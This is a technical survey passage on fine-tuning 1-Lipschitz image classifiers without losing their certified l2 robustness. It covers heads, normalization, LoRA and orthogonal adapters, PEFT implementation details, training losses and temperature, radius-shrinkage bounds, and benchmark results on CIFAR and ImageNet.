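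Enlarging the whole head leaves the proved radius unchanged, as with the tripled scores earlier, so long rows aren't harmful in themselves. The problem is that they lower the loss without moving the classes apart. In the example above, features only 0.25 from the boundary produce a lead of 3.0, which gives a two-class cross-entropy loss below 0.05. With perpendicular rows of length 1, the features would have to be 2.12 from the boundary to reach the same loss.

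Singla and colleagues therefore divide each row by its length before computing the scores, a method they call last layer normalization. Each row can then point in any direction, but the distance between any two rows is at most 2. On CIFAR-100, replacing the orthogonal head of a 15-layer network with a normalized one raised clean accuracy by 4.80 percentage points and CRA at 36/255 by 4.71. They trained these networks from scratch, so the gain for a new head on a frozen backbone may differ, though the certificate is available in either case.

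### Heads with hidden layers

A linear head can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so a head with a hidden layer may do better if the backbone is frozen and its features suit the new task badly. The argument from features to inputs still works. If the head's prediction can't change within distance $R$ of $g(x)$, the network's prediction can't change within distance $R$ of $x$, so we only need to find $R$ for the head.

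The easiest way to get a bound is to multiply norms. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for ReLU networks, with proofs checked in the programming language Dafny. It multiplies the spectral norms of all layers except the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between two classes' rows in the last layer. If the head's hidden layer has a norm of 4 and the final rows differ by a vector of length 3, a lead of 3.0 again certifies a radius of 0.25. The bound is safe but often loose, because an input direction that the hidden layer stretches by 4 may have little effect on the last layer's output.

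Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, use the curvature of the head to get a better radius. Their head has one hidden layer with the softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU. A simplified bound shows why curvature matters. Let $z$ be the lead over a rival at $g(x)$, let $s$ be the steepness of that lead, and let $K$ limit how quickly the steepness can change. Moving the features by $r$ lowers the lead by at most $sr + Kr^2/2$, so the prediction is safe while

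$$sr + \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2 < z.$$

With $z = 3$ and $s = 12$, the radius is 0.25 for a flat boundary ($K = 0$) and 0.153 for $K = 100$. Singla and Feizi solve a convex optimization problem for each rival class, which gives an exact radius for many inputs.

Swapping in such a head without changing the training gave high clean accuracy but very small certificates, so they trained the head on perturbed features and added a penalty on its curvature. This takes less compute than ordinary adversarial training because the attack only has to pass through the head, not the whole network. The table compares the result with a row-normalized linear head, using a 15-layer backbone.

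| Dataset | Head | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 77.78% | 62.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer | 79.44% | 66.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear | 48.06% | 34.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | One hidden layer | 50.79% | 37.50% |

The networks with the new head also use a new kind of pooling, so the head accounts for only part of the improvement. The CIFAR-100 certificates are also incomplete. Singla and Feizi considered only the ten classes with the highest scores, because solving the problem for all 99 alternatives to the predicted class took too long. A class outside the top ten could still become the prediction within the reported radius if its score rises steeply enough. Anyone fine-tuning a network with many classes needs a bound for the omitted classes that is quick to compute, such as the product of norms.

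Another option is a prototype head, which stores one or more feature vectors for each class and predicts the class of the nearest one. The distance to a fixed prototype can't change by more than the features move. Suppose the nearest prototype is at distance 1.0 and the nearest one from any other class is at 1.6. Both distances can change, so the gap of 0.6 is halved, and the prediction is safe for every change smaller than 0.3. With only a few examples per class, one could use their average feature vector as the prototype and skip training.

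This too depends on a proven bound for the backbone. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares linear, support-vector and prototype heads on the same frozen backbone, a sensible way to isolate the head's effect. However, a term in the training loss only encourages the backbone to be Lipschitz and doesn't guarantee the constant, so the comparison tests robustness with attacks instead of certifying it.

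### Biases, scales and normalization

Bias-only tuning is the safest form of fine-tuning for the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the certificate calculation can ignore biases. This is true even in hidden layers, where a bias can change which branch of an activation an input reaches and so change the whole function. The margins still change, so the fine-tuner has to recompute each radius, but can reuse the old Lipschitz constant.

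Some methods add trainable scales, which multiply each feature by a learned number that starts at 1. The Lipschitz constant of such a layer is the largest of these numbers in absolute value, so if one grows to 1.3, the constant does too. Clamping the numbers between −1 and 1 keeps the constant at or below 1.

Batch normalization contains a trainable scale and a division. At inference it computes

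$$x_i \mapsto \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \epsilon}} + \beta_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are the stored mean and variance of channel $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The shift $\beta_i$ is harmless. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{v_i + \epsilon}$, so a channel with a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\gamma_i = 1$ is stretched by a factor of 5. Clamping $\gamma_i$ alone therefore isn't enough.

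The normalization layer is linear at inference, so it can be combined with the convolution before it. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute one Lipschitz constant for the pair. This constant is never larger than the product of the two separate constants, and can be much smaller if the convolution produces little output in the channels that normalization enlarges.

Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, is worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the current input's features, so it isn't linear even at inference. When those features are almost equal, it magnifies their differences by up to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 316 with the common setting $\epsilon = 0.00001$, so adding one such layer would make the certificate useless.

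### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable matrix to it:

$$W' = W + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\alpha}{r}B^\top A$$

Here $A$ and $B$ have $r$ rows each, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 1,024 × 1,024 layer with $r = 8$ has 16,384 trainable numbers instead of about a million. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the network is unchanged at first and its certificates are still valid.

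Once training begins, the only general guarantee is $\|W'\| \le \|W\| + \|\Delta\|$. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Adding 0.1 to its top-left entry raises the spectral norm to 1.1, the most the bound allows. Adding 0.1 to its top-right entry instead raises the norm to 1.051. Subtracting 0.1 from the top-left entry leaves the norm at 1, because the layer now shrinks one direction and preserves the other.

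On a square orthogonal layer, an ordinary LoRA update will almost always break the bound. Since $\Delta$ has low rank, it maps many input directions to zero. If $v$ is one of these directions, the updated layer still sends it to $Wv$, which has the same length as $v$. If $\Delta$ sends some other input $u$ partly along $Wv$, then adding a small multiple of $u$ to $v$, with the right sign, gives an input that the layer lengthens. To keep the bound, the outputs of $\Delta$ must therefore be orthogonal to $Wv$ for every such $v$, and nothing in LoRA's training makes $A$ and $B$ satisfy this condition.

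*PiSSA* and *LoRA+*, two popular variants of LoRA, don't help because they also leave the singular values unconstrained, as *CRMA* (2026) points out. *CRMA* proposes an adapter with a built-in spectral bound. DoRA adds a free scale for each output, so it has the same problem with scales described above.

One repair is to divide $W + \Delta$ by its spectral norm, but doing this only after training doesn't improve any certificate. In a plain chain of layers with ReLU or MaxMin, dividing one layer's weights by 1.05, along with the biases from that layer onwards, also divides every score by 1.05. The Lipschitz bound and the margin shrink by the same factor, so the certified radius is the same as with the larger bound. Dividing during training is more useful, because the training loss then reflects the smaller margin and the optimizer can respond. CARTL did this for its tuned layers, though without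 a valid norm for convolutions.

The alternative is to limit $\Delta$ from the start. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, use the map

$$\Delta = 2B^\top S A, \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

where a Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ from free parameters, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of chosen limits. If every entry of $S$ is $\delta$, the spectral norm of $\Delta$ is at most $\delta$ for any parameter values, for the same reason as in the sandwich layer. The map can also reach every matrix of rank at most $r$ within the limit, so it gives up nothing unnecessarily.

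This lets the fine-tuner choose $\delta$ in advance. With $\delta = 0.035$, the earlier 20-layer network with a margin of 0.4 just keeps its certificate at 36/255, because its bound at most doubles. Using $(1 - \delta)W + \Delta$ instead keeps the bound at 1, but it shrinks the pretrained signal to 0.965 of its length in each layer, or 0.49 after 20 layers, so it loses about as much as letting the bound double. Adapting only a few layers, with a larger $\delta$ for each, would be better.

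Wang and colleagues tested their method on language models and vision transformers, and measured accuracy and forgetting, not certified robustness. In the vision experiments, the method adapted about as well as LoRA and forgot less of the original task. They also compared it with DeLoRA, which limits the Frobenius norm of the added matrix. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so this limit also bounds the spectral norm, which would be enough for a certificate. But the limit is fixed only if DeLoRA's scaling factor is frozen, because training the factor lets the norm grow without bound.

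Some adapters are small networks that run alongside a layer and add their output to the layer's. As with a residual connection, this can raise the bound to 2. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) divides a sum of $N$ branches by $N$, or by $\sqrt N$ if the network concatenates them instead. Dividing by 2 would immediately halve the pretrained layer's output, so unequal weights, such as 0.95 and 0.05, make more sense for an adapter.

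### Orthogonal adapters

Multiplication avoids the need for a budget. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, introduced for image generators, freezes $W$ and trains an orthogonal matrix $R$ that starts as the identity:

$$W' = WR, \qquad W'W'^\top = WRR^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The singular values of a matrix $W$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, so OFT preserves all of them. A dense layer with a spectral norm of 1 keeps that norm however long it is trained. Some implementations multiply on the other side, which also preserves the singular values.

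Qiu and colleagues designed OFT to preserve the angles between a layer's neurons, which they believed hold much of what an image generator has learned. The Lipschitz bound is a by-product, but it makes OFT a natural choice for 1-Lipschitz networks. OFT also works on exported checkpoints because the plain matrices stay frozen and the adapter supplies its own map, so the fine-tuner doesn't have to restore the original.

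A full $R$ for a 1,024-dimensional input has 523,776 free parameters. OFT reduces this by splitting the input into blocks and rotating each block separately. For a 128 × 128 layer with eight blocks, it trains 960 numbers, compared with 2,048 for LoRA of rank 8, but features in different blocks can't mix. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) solves this with BOFT, which multiplies several sparse orthogonal matrices that each pair the features differently, like the steps of a fast Fourier transform. Ten such matrices can connect all 1,024 features using 5,120 rotation angles. The bound is unaffected because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

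Preserving every singular value also limits OFT. If a pretrained layer suppresses a direction, OFT can change which input feature falls in that direction, but not how strongly the layer suppresses that direction.

For convolutions, OFT flattens the kernel into a matrix and rotates it, which preserves the matrix's singular values but not the convolution's. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere leaves an image unchanged. Flattened, it is a vector of nine numbers with norm 1, and a rotation can turn it into nine entries of 1/3. The new kernel triples the brightness of a uniform image. A safe version would apply the same orthogonal matrix to the channels at every position, without mixing positions.

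### What the software actually computes

The guarantee requires $R$ to be exactly orthogonal, but in common software it often isn't. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the formulas of many fine-tuning methods with their code, including code in PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library. They found that the code departs from the formulas in two ways that matter for a certificate.

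The first concerns the Cayley transform, $C(Q) = (I + Q)(I - Q)^{-1}$, where $Q$ is skew-symmetric. To avoid computing an inverse, PEFT replaces it with a short series. Hugging Face's *OFT* documentation lists this as the default, with five terms. Since version 0.18, according to Li and colleagues, the result is

$$R = I + 2Q + 2Q^2 + 2Q^3 + Q^4.$$

This polynomial equals $(I + Q)(I + Q + Q^2 + Q^3)$. The second factor is $(I - Q)^{-1}(I - Q^4)$, by the usual formula for a geometric sum. Therefore

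$$R = C(Q)\,(I - Q^4).$$

$C(Q)$ is orthogonal and preserves lengths, so any stretching or shrinking comes from $I - Q^4$. The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs $\pm iq$ (an odd-sized one also has a zero). Raising $\pm iq$ to the fourth power gives $q^4$, so $I - Q^4$ multiplies lengths in the corresponding plane by $|1 - q^4|$. The spectral norm of $R$ is the largest of these factors.

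| $q$ | Intended rotation | Length factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11° | 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 33° | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 53° | 0.938 |
| 1 | 90° | 0 |
| 1.19 | 100° | 1.005 |
| 1.3 | 105° | 1.856 |

For small $q$ the layer shrinks its input slightly, so certificates remain valid but margins may get smaller. A signal that lost 6% of its length in each of 20 layers would end up at about a quarter of its original length. At $q = 1$ the layer maps a whole plane to zero. The factor exceeds 1 when $q^4 > 2$, or $q$ above about 1.19, and the layer can then break the bound.

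Fine-tuning often makes only small changes, so many runs will stay well below this threshold, but the default settings don't enforce it. The default block size is 32 features, and for a random skew-symmetric matrix of that size, entries of around 0.1 are enough to bring the largest $q$ near 1.19. PEFT has an option, `coft`, that restricts the rotation, but it is off by default.

Repeated merging makes the shrinkage worse. In a simulation with blocks of eight and entries near 0.05, Li and colleagues repeatedly merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. The matrix $WW^\top$ shrank by about 0.2% after one cycle, 6% after 50 and 22% after 200. An exact orthogonal map would have left $WW^\top$ unchanged apart from rounding.

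The other departure is a free scale. PEFT's version of BOFT computes $\mathrm{diag}(s)\,WR^\top$, where $R$ is exactly orthogonal but $s$ contains an unconstrained trainable number for each output. If $W$ is square and orthogonal, the spectral norm of the adapted layer is the largest $|s_i|$. Qiu and colleagues introduced this scale in a variant of OFT because scaling a neuron doesn't change its angles to the others. They found that the variant generally performed better, which is a good reason to use it in an image generator but doesn't help certify robustness.

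The table below shows when each version can stretch a dense layer whose norm started at 1. The threshold for versions 0.16 and 0.17 follows from Li and colleagues' formula for their series, which has a different last coefficient.

| Implementation | Departure from exact OFT | Can break the bound when |
|---|---|---|
| PEFT OFT 0.14 and 0.15 | Free output scale | Any $\lvert s_i\rvert$ exceeds 1 |
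| PEFT OFT 0.16 and 0.17, series on | Truncated series | $q$ exceeds 1 |
| PEFT OFT from 0.18, default | Truncated series | $q$ exceeds 1.19 |
| PEFT OFT from 0.16, series off | None | Never, apart from rounding |
| PEFT BOFT | Free output scale | Any $\lvert s_i\rvert$ exceeds 1 |

In current versions of OFT, setting `use_cayley_neumann=False` before training restores the exact map. For BOFT, the fine-tuner has to freeze the scales at 1 or clamp them. Neither change covers parts listed under `modules_to_save`, the PEFT option for training other modules in full. A new head is usually listed there, and it needs the row-difference certificate.

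## Training for certified accuracy on the new data

A network that satisfies its Lipschitz bound has valid certificates, but their radii can be too small to be useful. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture twice on CIFAR-10, changing only one setting of the loss. One network classified 93.2% of test images correctly but had a CRA of 0.0% at 36/255. The other had 76.8% accuracy and a CRA of 61.7% at the same radius.

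Their loss divides the scores $s$ by $\mathrm{std}(s) + t$ before computing cross-entropy, where std is the standard deviation and $t$ is the setting they changed. At $t = 0$, shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss doesn't keep the margins large. At $t = 0.1$, a network with tiny scores can't reach a low loss, so minimizing the loss spreads the scores apart.

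In a 1-Lipschitz network, the layers fix the denominator of the certified radius, and training sets the numerator, which is the margin. The choice of loss is therefore one of the most important decisions in fine-tuning the network.

### Losses that enlarge margins

Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. This is the margin if the network is right, and it is negative if the network is wrong. An image counts towards CRA at radius $\varepsilon$ when $M$ is at least $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 for $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 36/255$. The hinge loss penalizes any shortfall:

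$$\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M)$$

An image with $M = 0.4$ adds nothing to this loss, and one with $M = 0.15$ adds 0.05.

Cross-entropy with an offset $m$ and a temperature $t$ is a smoother version. It subtracts $m$ from the score of the correct class, divides all the scores by $t$, computes ordinary cross-entropy and multiplies the result by $t$. For two classes this gives

$$t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{(m - M)/t}\big),$$

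which approaches the hinge loss $\max(0, m - M)$ as $t$ shrinks. Brau and colleagues give $m = \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ as a typical offset, and Prach and Lampert set both $m$ and $t$ to 1/4 in most of their experiments.

The temperature determines which images most influence training. The table measures this influence by how fast each loss falls as $M$ grows. The network misclassifies the first image and classifies the other two correctly, with radii of 0.071 and 0.283.

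| Loss | $M = -0.1$ | $M = 0.1$ | $M = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge for 36/255 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, $t = 1$, no offset | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy, $t = 1/16$, no offset | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy, $t = 1/4$, offset 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With $t = 1$, the cross-entropy gradient is almost as large for the safest image as for the misclassified one, so training may raise the average margin while lowering accuracy. With $t = 1/16$, the gradient comes mostly from the misclassified image and is small for the middle image, which is correctly classified but needs a larger margin to be certified at radius 36/255. Adding the offset keeps the middle image's gradient from becoming too small.

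These losses only work as intended if the head can't inflate the scores, so a new linear head needs normalized rows or a similar constraint. Normalizing the rows changes the target margin. For a radius $\varepsilon$, the correct class's score must exceed each other class's score by at least $\varepsilon$ times the length of the difference between their two rows. This margin can be as large as $2\varepsilon$, instead of $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.

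Other losses set the target separately for each image. GloRo, a training method for networks with a known Lipschitz bound, adds an artificial class whose score is the best rival's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. If a real class still scores highest, the prediction is certified at radius $\varepsilon$, so ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains directly for certification. EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, extends this idea. According to Brau and colleagues, its offset depends on the current image's runner-up class, so it applies the large radius to the closest class rather than equally to every class.

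Logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues introduced with their block reflector layer, also reduces the effort spent on images that are already safe:

$$-T\,(1 - p_y)^{\beta}\,\log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and a temperature $T$. With $\beta = 2$, the extra factor is 0.25 at $p_y = 0.5$ but 0.01 at $p_y = 0.9$. An earlier method, certificate regularization, rewards every increase in the margin, even when the margin is already large. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization added and 0.284 with logit annealing.

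Lai and colleagues justify their loss with a theorem that gives a lower limit on the average margin loss of a network with little capacity. For 1-Lipschitz networks, however, their estimate of capacity grows with the length of the inputs and is far above 1 for CIFAR images, which makes the lower limit negative and therefore uninformative. The measured benefit is small. Adding logit annealing to their largest CIFAR-10 network raised CRA by 0.4 percentage points at 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 at 108/255. On ImageNet, the gains were 1.2 and 2.1 points.

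### Choosing between accuracy and robustness

The temperature has a much larger effect. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures. The paper multiplies the scores by $\tau$ instead of dividing them by $t$, so $\tau = 1/t$.

| $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
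|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best $\tau$ is 2 at a radius of 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Lowering $\tau$ from 8 to 4 reduces accuracy by less than a point and raises CRA at 36/255 by 12 points. The accuracies are low because the network is small and Béthune and colleagues used no data augmentation. Another small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy with a well-chosen loss and augmented images.

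A network with a low CRA may still resist attacks. At $\tau = 8$ and a radius of 108/255, CRA was only 2.0%, but the network classified 38.8% of the test images correctly under PGD with the same Euclidean limit. At $\tau = 0.25$, the figures were 29.7% and 35.1%. Lowering $\tau$ therefore mainly brings CRA closer to accuracy under PGD. Only CRA is proven, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap at $\tau = 8$.

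As $\tau$ approaches zero, cross-entropy gives every image equal weight, so training maximizes the average value of $M$. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the network with the largest average has an error rate close to 50%, because widening large margins raises the average more than correcting mistakes does. The HKR loss, $-M + \alpha\max(0, m - M)$, lets the user balance the average against a hinge penalty on values of $M$ below $m$, with a larger $\alpha$ giving the penalty more weight.

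Papers define temperature differently, so readers need to check the definition before copying a value. A high temperature favours accuracy in the convention of Béthune and colleagues, which *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* also follows, but it favours large radii in that of Brau and colleagues. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 255 times larger, so the same $\tau$ is in effect 255 times higher. Doubling $\tau$ doubles the gradients unless the loss is multiplied by $t$, so Béthune and colleagues halved the learning rate when they doubled $\tau$.

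The best temperature depends on the amount of training data. On all 50,000 training images, $\tau = 8$ gave 12 points higher clean accuracy than $\tau = 1$. With only 1,000 images, $\tau = 8$ gave slightly lower clean accuracy (37.8% against 38.5%) and much lower CRA at 36/255 (25.4% against 31.3%). When fine-tuning on a small dataset, it therefore makes sense to start with a lower $\tau$ than the one that worked for a large pretraining dataset.

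The final training temperature $\tau$ seems to matter more than the initial one. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed temperature for 200 epochs, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200. One network went from $\tau = 1$ to 2 and another from 4 to 2. They finished with 77.5% and 77.2% validation accuracy, and their predictions matched on 93.5% of the validation images. Some networks with a high $\tau$ needed more epochs to catch up. This suggests that continuing to train a pretrained network at a new temperature can change its balance of accuracy and robustness, at least on the same dataset.

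### How fast a radius can shrink

Fine-tuning can also reduce the radii of the network's existing predictions. In a 1-Lipschitz network, we can bound this loss using the size of the weight changes. Suppose the network $F$ has $K$ layers, and fine-tuning changes the effective weight of layer $k$ from $W_k$ to $W_k + \Delta_k$, giving the network $F'$. Let $z_{k-1}$ be the input to layer $k$ in $F$.

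Replace the layers one at a time, starting with the last. When we replace layer $k$, the layers before it are still the old ones, so its input is $z_{k-1}$ both before and after the replacement. Its output therefore moves by at most $\|\Delta_k\|\,\|z_{k-1}\|$. The layers after it are already the new ones, and because they are 1-Lipschitz, they can't enlarge this difference. Adding up all the replacements gives

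$$\|F'(x) - F(x)\| \le S, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\Delta_k\|\,\|z_{k-1}\|.$$

By the argument used to prove the certificate, moving the scores by a distance $S$ reduces the predicted class's lead over any rival by at most $\sqrt2\,S$. The radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, so

$$r' \ge r - S.$$

If $S$ is smaller than the old radius, the prediction can't have changed.

Suppose a network has 20 layers, the change in each layer has spectral norm 0.0001, and each layer's input has length 28, which is about the length of a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then $S = 20 \times 0.0001 \times 28 = 0.056$. A radius of 0.283 stays above 0.227, which is still enough for the certificate at 36/255 (about 0.141).

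The bound requires every layer of the new network, including activations and pooling, to be 1-Lipschitz, and each class score to stand for the same class as before. The changes $\Delta_k$ are in the effective weights, not the free parameters. For a convolution, $\|\Delta_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the change can stretch the layer's input, not the norm of the flattened kernel. If the biases change too, $S$ must also include the length of each bias change. If every layer maps zero to zero, the inputs to later layers can't be longer than the image. With biases they can be, so the fine-tuner should measure their lengths.

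The bound can't be made much tighter without more information about the network. Suppose 20 layers each pass two scores through unchanged, and the vector of scores has length 28. The scores differ by 0.4, so both are close to 19.8. If fine-tuning rotates each layer by 0.0001 radians in the same direction, the vector turns by 0.002 radians in total. The difference between the scores falls by about $0.002 \times 39.6 = 0.079$, and the radius falls from 0.283 to 0.227, which is the largest drop the bound allows.

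Small weight changes use up the allowance. In the 20-layer example, changes of 0.00026 per layer are enough to lose the guarantee at 36/255, and changes of 0.00051 could reduce the radius to zero. Béthune and colleagues prove that the gradient for any layer's weights is at most the gradient with respect to the scores times the length of the layer's input. For cross-entropy with $\tau = 1$, the first factor is at most $\sqrt2$. A plain gradient step on the effective weights with a learning rate of 0.001 can therefore change a matrix by up to $0.001 \times \sqrt2 \times 28 = 0.04$, or 400 times the change in the example. Real gradients are usually much smaller and partly cancel over many steps, but the worst-case guarantee can't be based on that. The guarantee is most useful for very small updates, or when most layers are frozen and contribute nothing to $S$.

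Even very light updates have no useful guarantee if the layers can amplify their inputs. Suppose each of the 20 layers can double the length of its input. The layers before layer $k$ can then enlarge its input by a factor of $2^{k-1}$, and the layers after it can enlarge the resulting error by a factor of $2^{20-k}$. Every term in the sum is therefore multiplied by $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, and the same weight changes could move the scores by more than 29,000.

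### What recent networks achieve

The table gives clean accuracy and CRA for LipNeXt (Hu et al., 2026) and BRONet (Lai et al., 2025), which uses block reflector layers. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The "Generated" column shows whether the training data included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network, parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
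|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
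| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512M | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet, 75M | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
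| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

These results all come from training on the dataset named in the row. They show what the architectures can achieve on that dataset, but they don't measure how much CRA survives fine-tuning on a different one.

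Larger networks don't always have larger certified radii. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and CRA at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues saw CRA fall further as they enlarged the network, while clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the large margins a network learns on its training images don't carry over to new ones.

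Generated images largely fixed the problem. They raised the CRA of the 256-million-parameter network by 6 points at 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. But they may not help as much on a specialized new task. Prach and Lampert point out that one widely used set of generated CIFAR-10 images had been filtered by a model trained on 940 million images, so it drew on far more data than the CIFAR-10 training set. Someone fine-tuning on medical scans, for example, would need a generator that produces realistic scans.

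ImageNet is large enough that LipNeXt kept improving as the model grew. On a 400-class subset, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised CRA at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points. On the full dataset, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet with generated images, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher.

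The choice of radius also matters on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the network trained for 36/255, and its CRA at a radius of 1 was 22.4%.

### Why margins need so much data

Prach and Lampert showed that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the training data very well if they train for long enough, so fitting is less of an obstacle than the earlier *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* suggested. A simple dense network trained for 3,000 epochs with a large offset and no augmentation had almost perfect CRA on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1. Its CRA on the test images was much lower.

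Béthune and colleagues showed the same thing by assigning random classes to the CIFAR-100 training images and training a small 1-Lipschitz network to memorize them. With the HKR loss, the network had 99.8% accuracy and 91% CRA at 36/255 on the training images. With cross-entropy at $\tau = 256$, training accuracy was almost identical, but CRA was only 38.2%. On the test images, CRA was zero in both cases. Someone fine-tuning a network therefore can't judge its certified accuracy from the training images.

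More training data substantially improves CRA. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that the total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of CRA at 36/255. At that rate, a similar task with 5,000 images instead of 50,000 would have a CRA about 17 points lower.

The small network of Béthune and colleagues benefited less from additional images. At the best temperature for each dataset size, its CRA rose by 5 points between 1,000 and 2,500 images but by only 0.6 points between 25,000 and 50,000. It had probably reached the limit of what it could learn, so the 5-point rule seems to apply only to networks with spare capacity.

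Robust learning needs more data partly because it can't rely on the small, easily perturbed features that help ordinary classifiers. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which account for 98% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached 85% test accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% CRA. Prach and Lampert also constructed artificial problems in which one tiny feature reveals the label. A few examples are enough to learn an accurate classifier for these problems, but a robust classifier can't use that feature, and the number of examples needed to learn one grows exponentially with the input dimension.

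Good accuracy after fine-tuning on a small new dataset is therefore weak evidence of good CRA. The network may quickly learn the fragile features that separate the new classes without having enough data to learn to separate them by a useful distance.

### Transfer to a new dataset

Pretraining might make up for some of the missing data, but there seems to be no direct evidence. Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that pretrains a 1-Lipschitz network on one dataset, fine-tunes it on another and reports CRA before and after.

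The closest result concerns randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote with high probability. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a model pretrained on images with mixed levels of noise and then fine-tuned on clean images only. On pet photographs, it reached 91.8% clean accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a model trained only on clean images, and its certified accuracy was much better. On food photographs, it reached 83.6% clean accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the other model. Because the fine-tuning data contained no noise, the certified accuracy must have come from pretraining. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to 1-Lipschitz networks, which need large margins between their scores rather than stable votes under random noise.

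*CertViT* (2023) starts from a pretrained vision transformer and reduces its Lipschitz bound while keeping its accuracy close to the original. It shows that a model can gain certificates after pretraining, but not how a network that was 1-Lipschitz from the start performs on a new dataset.

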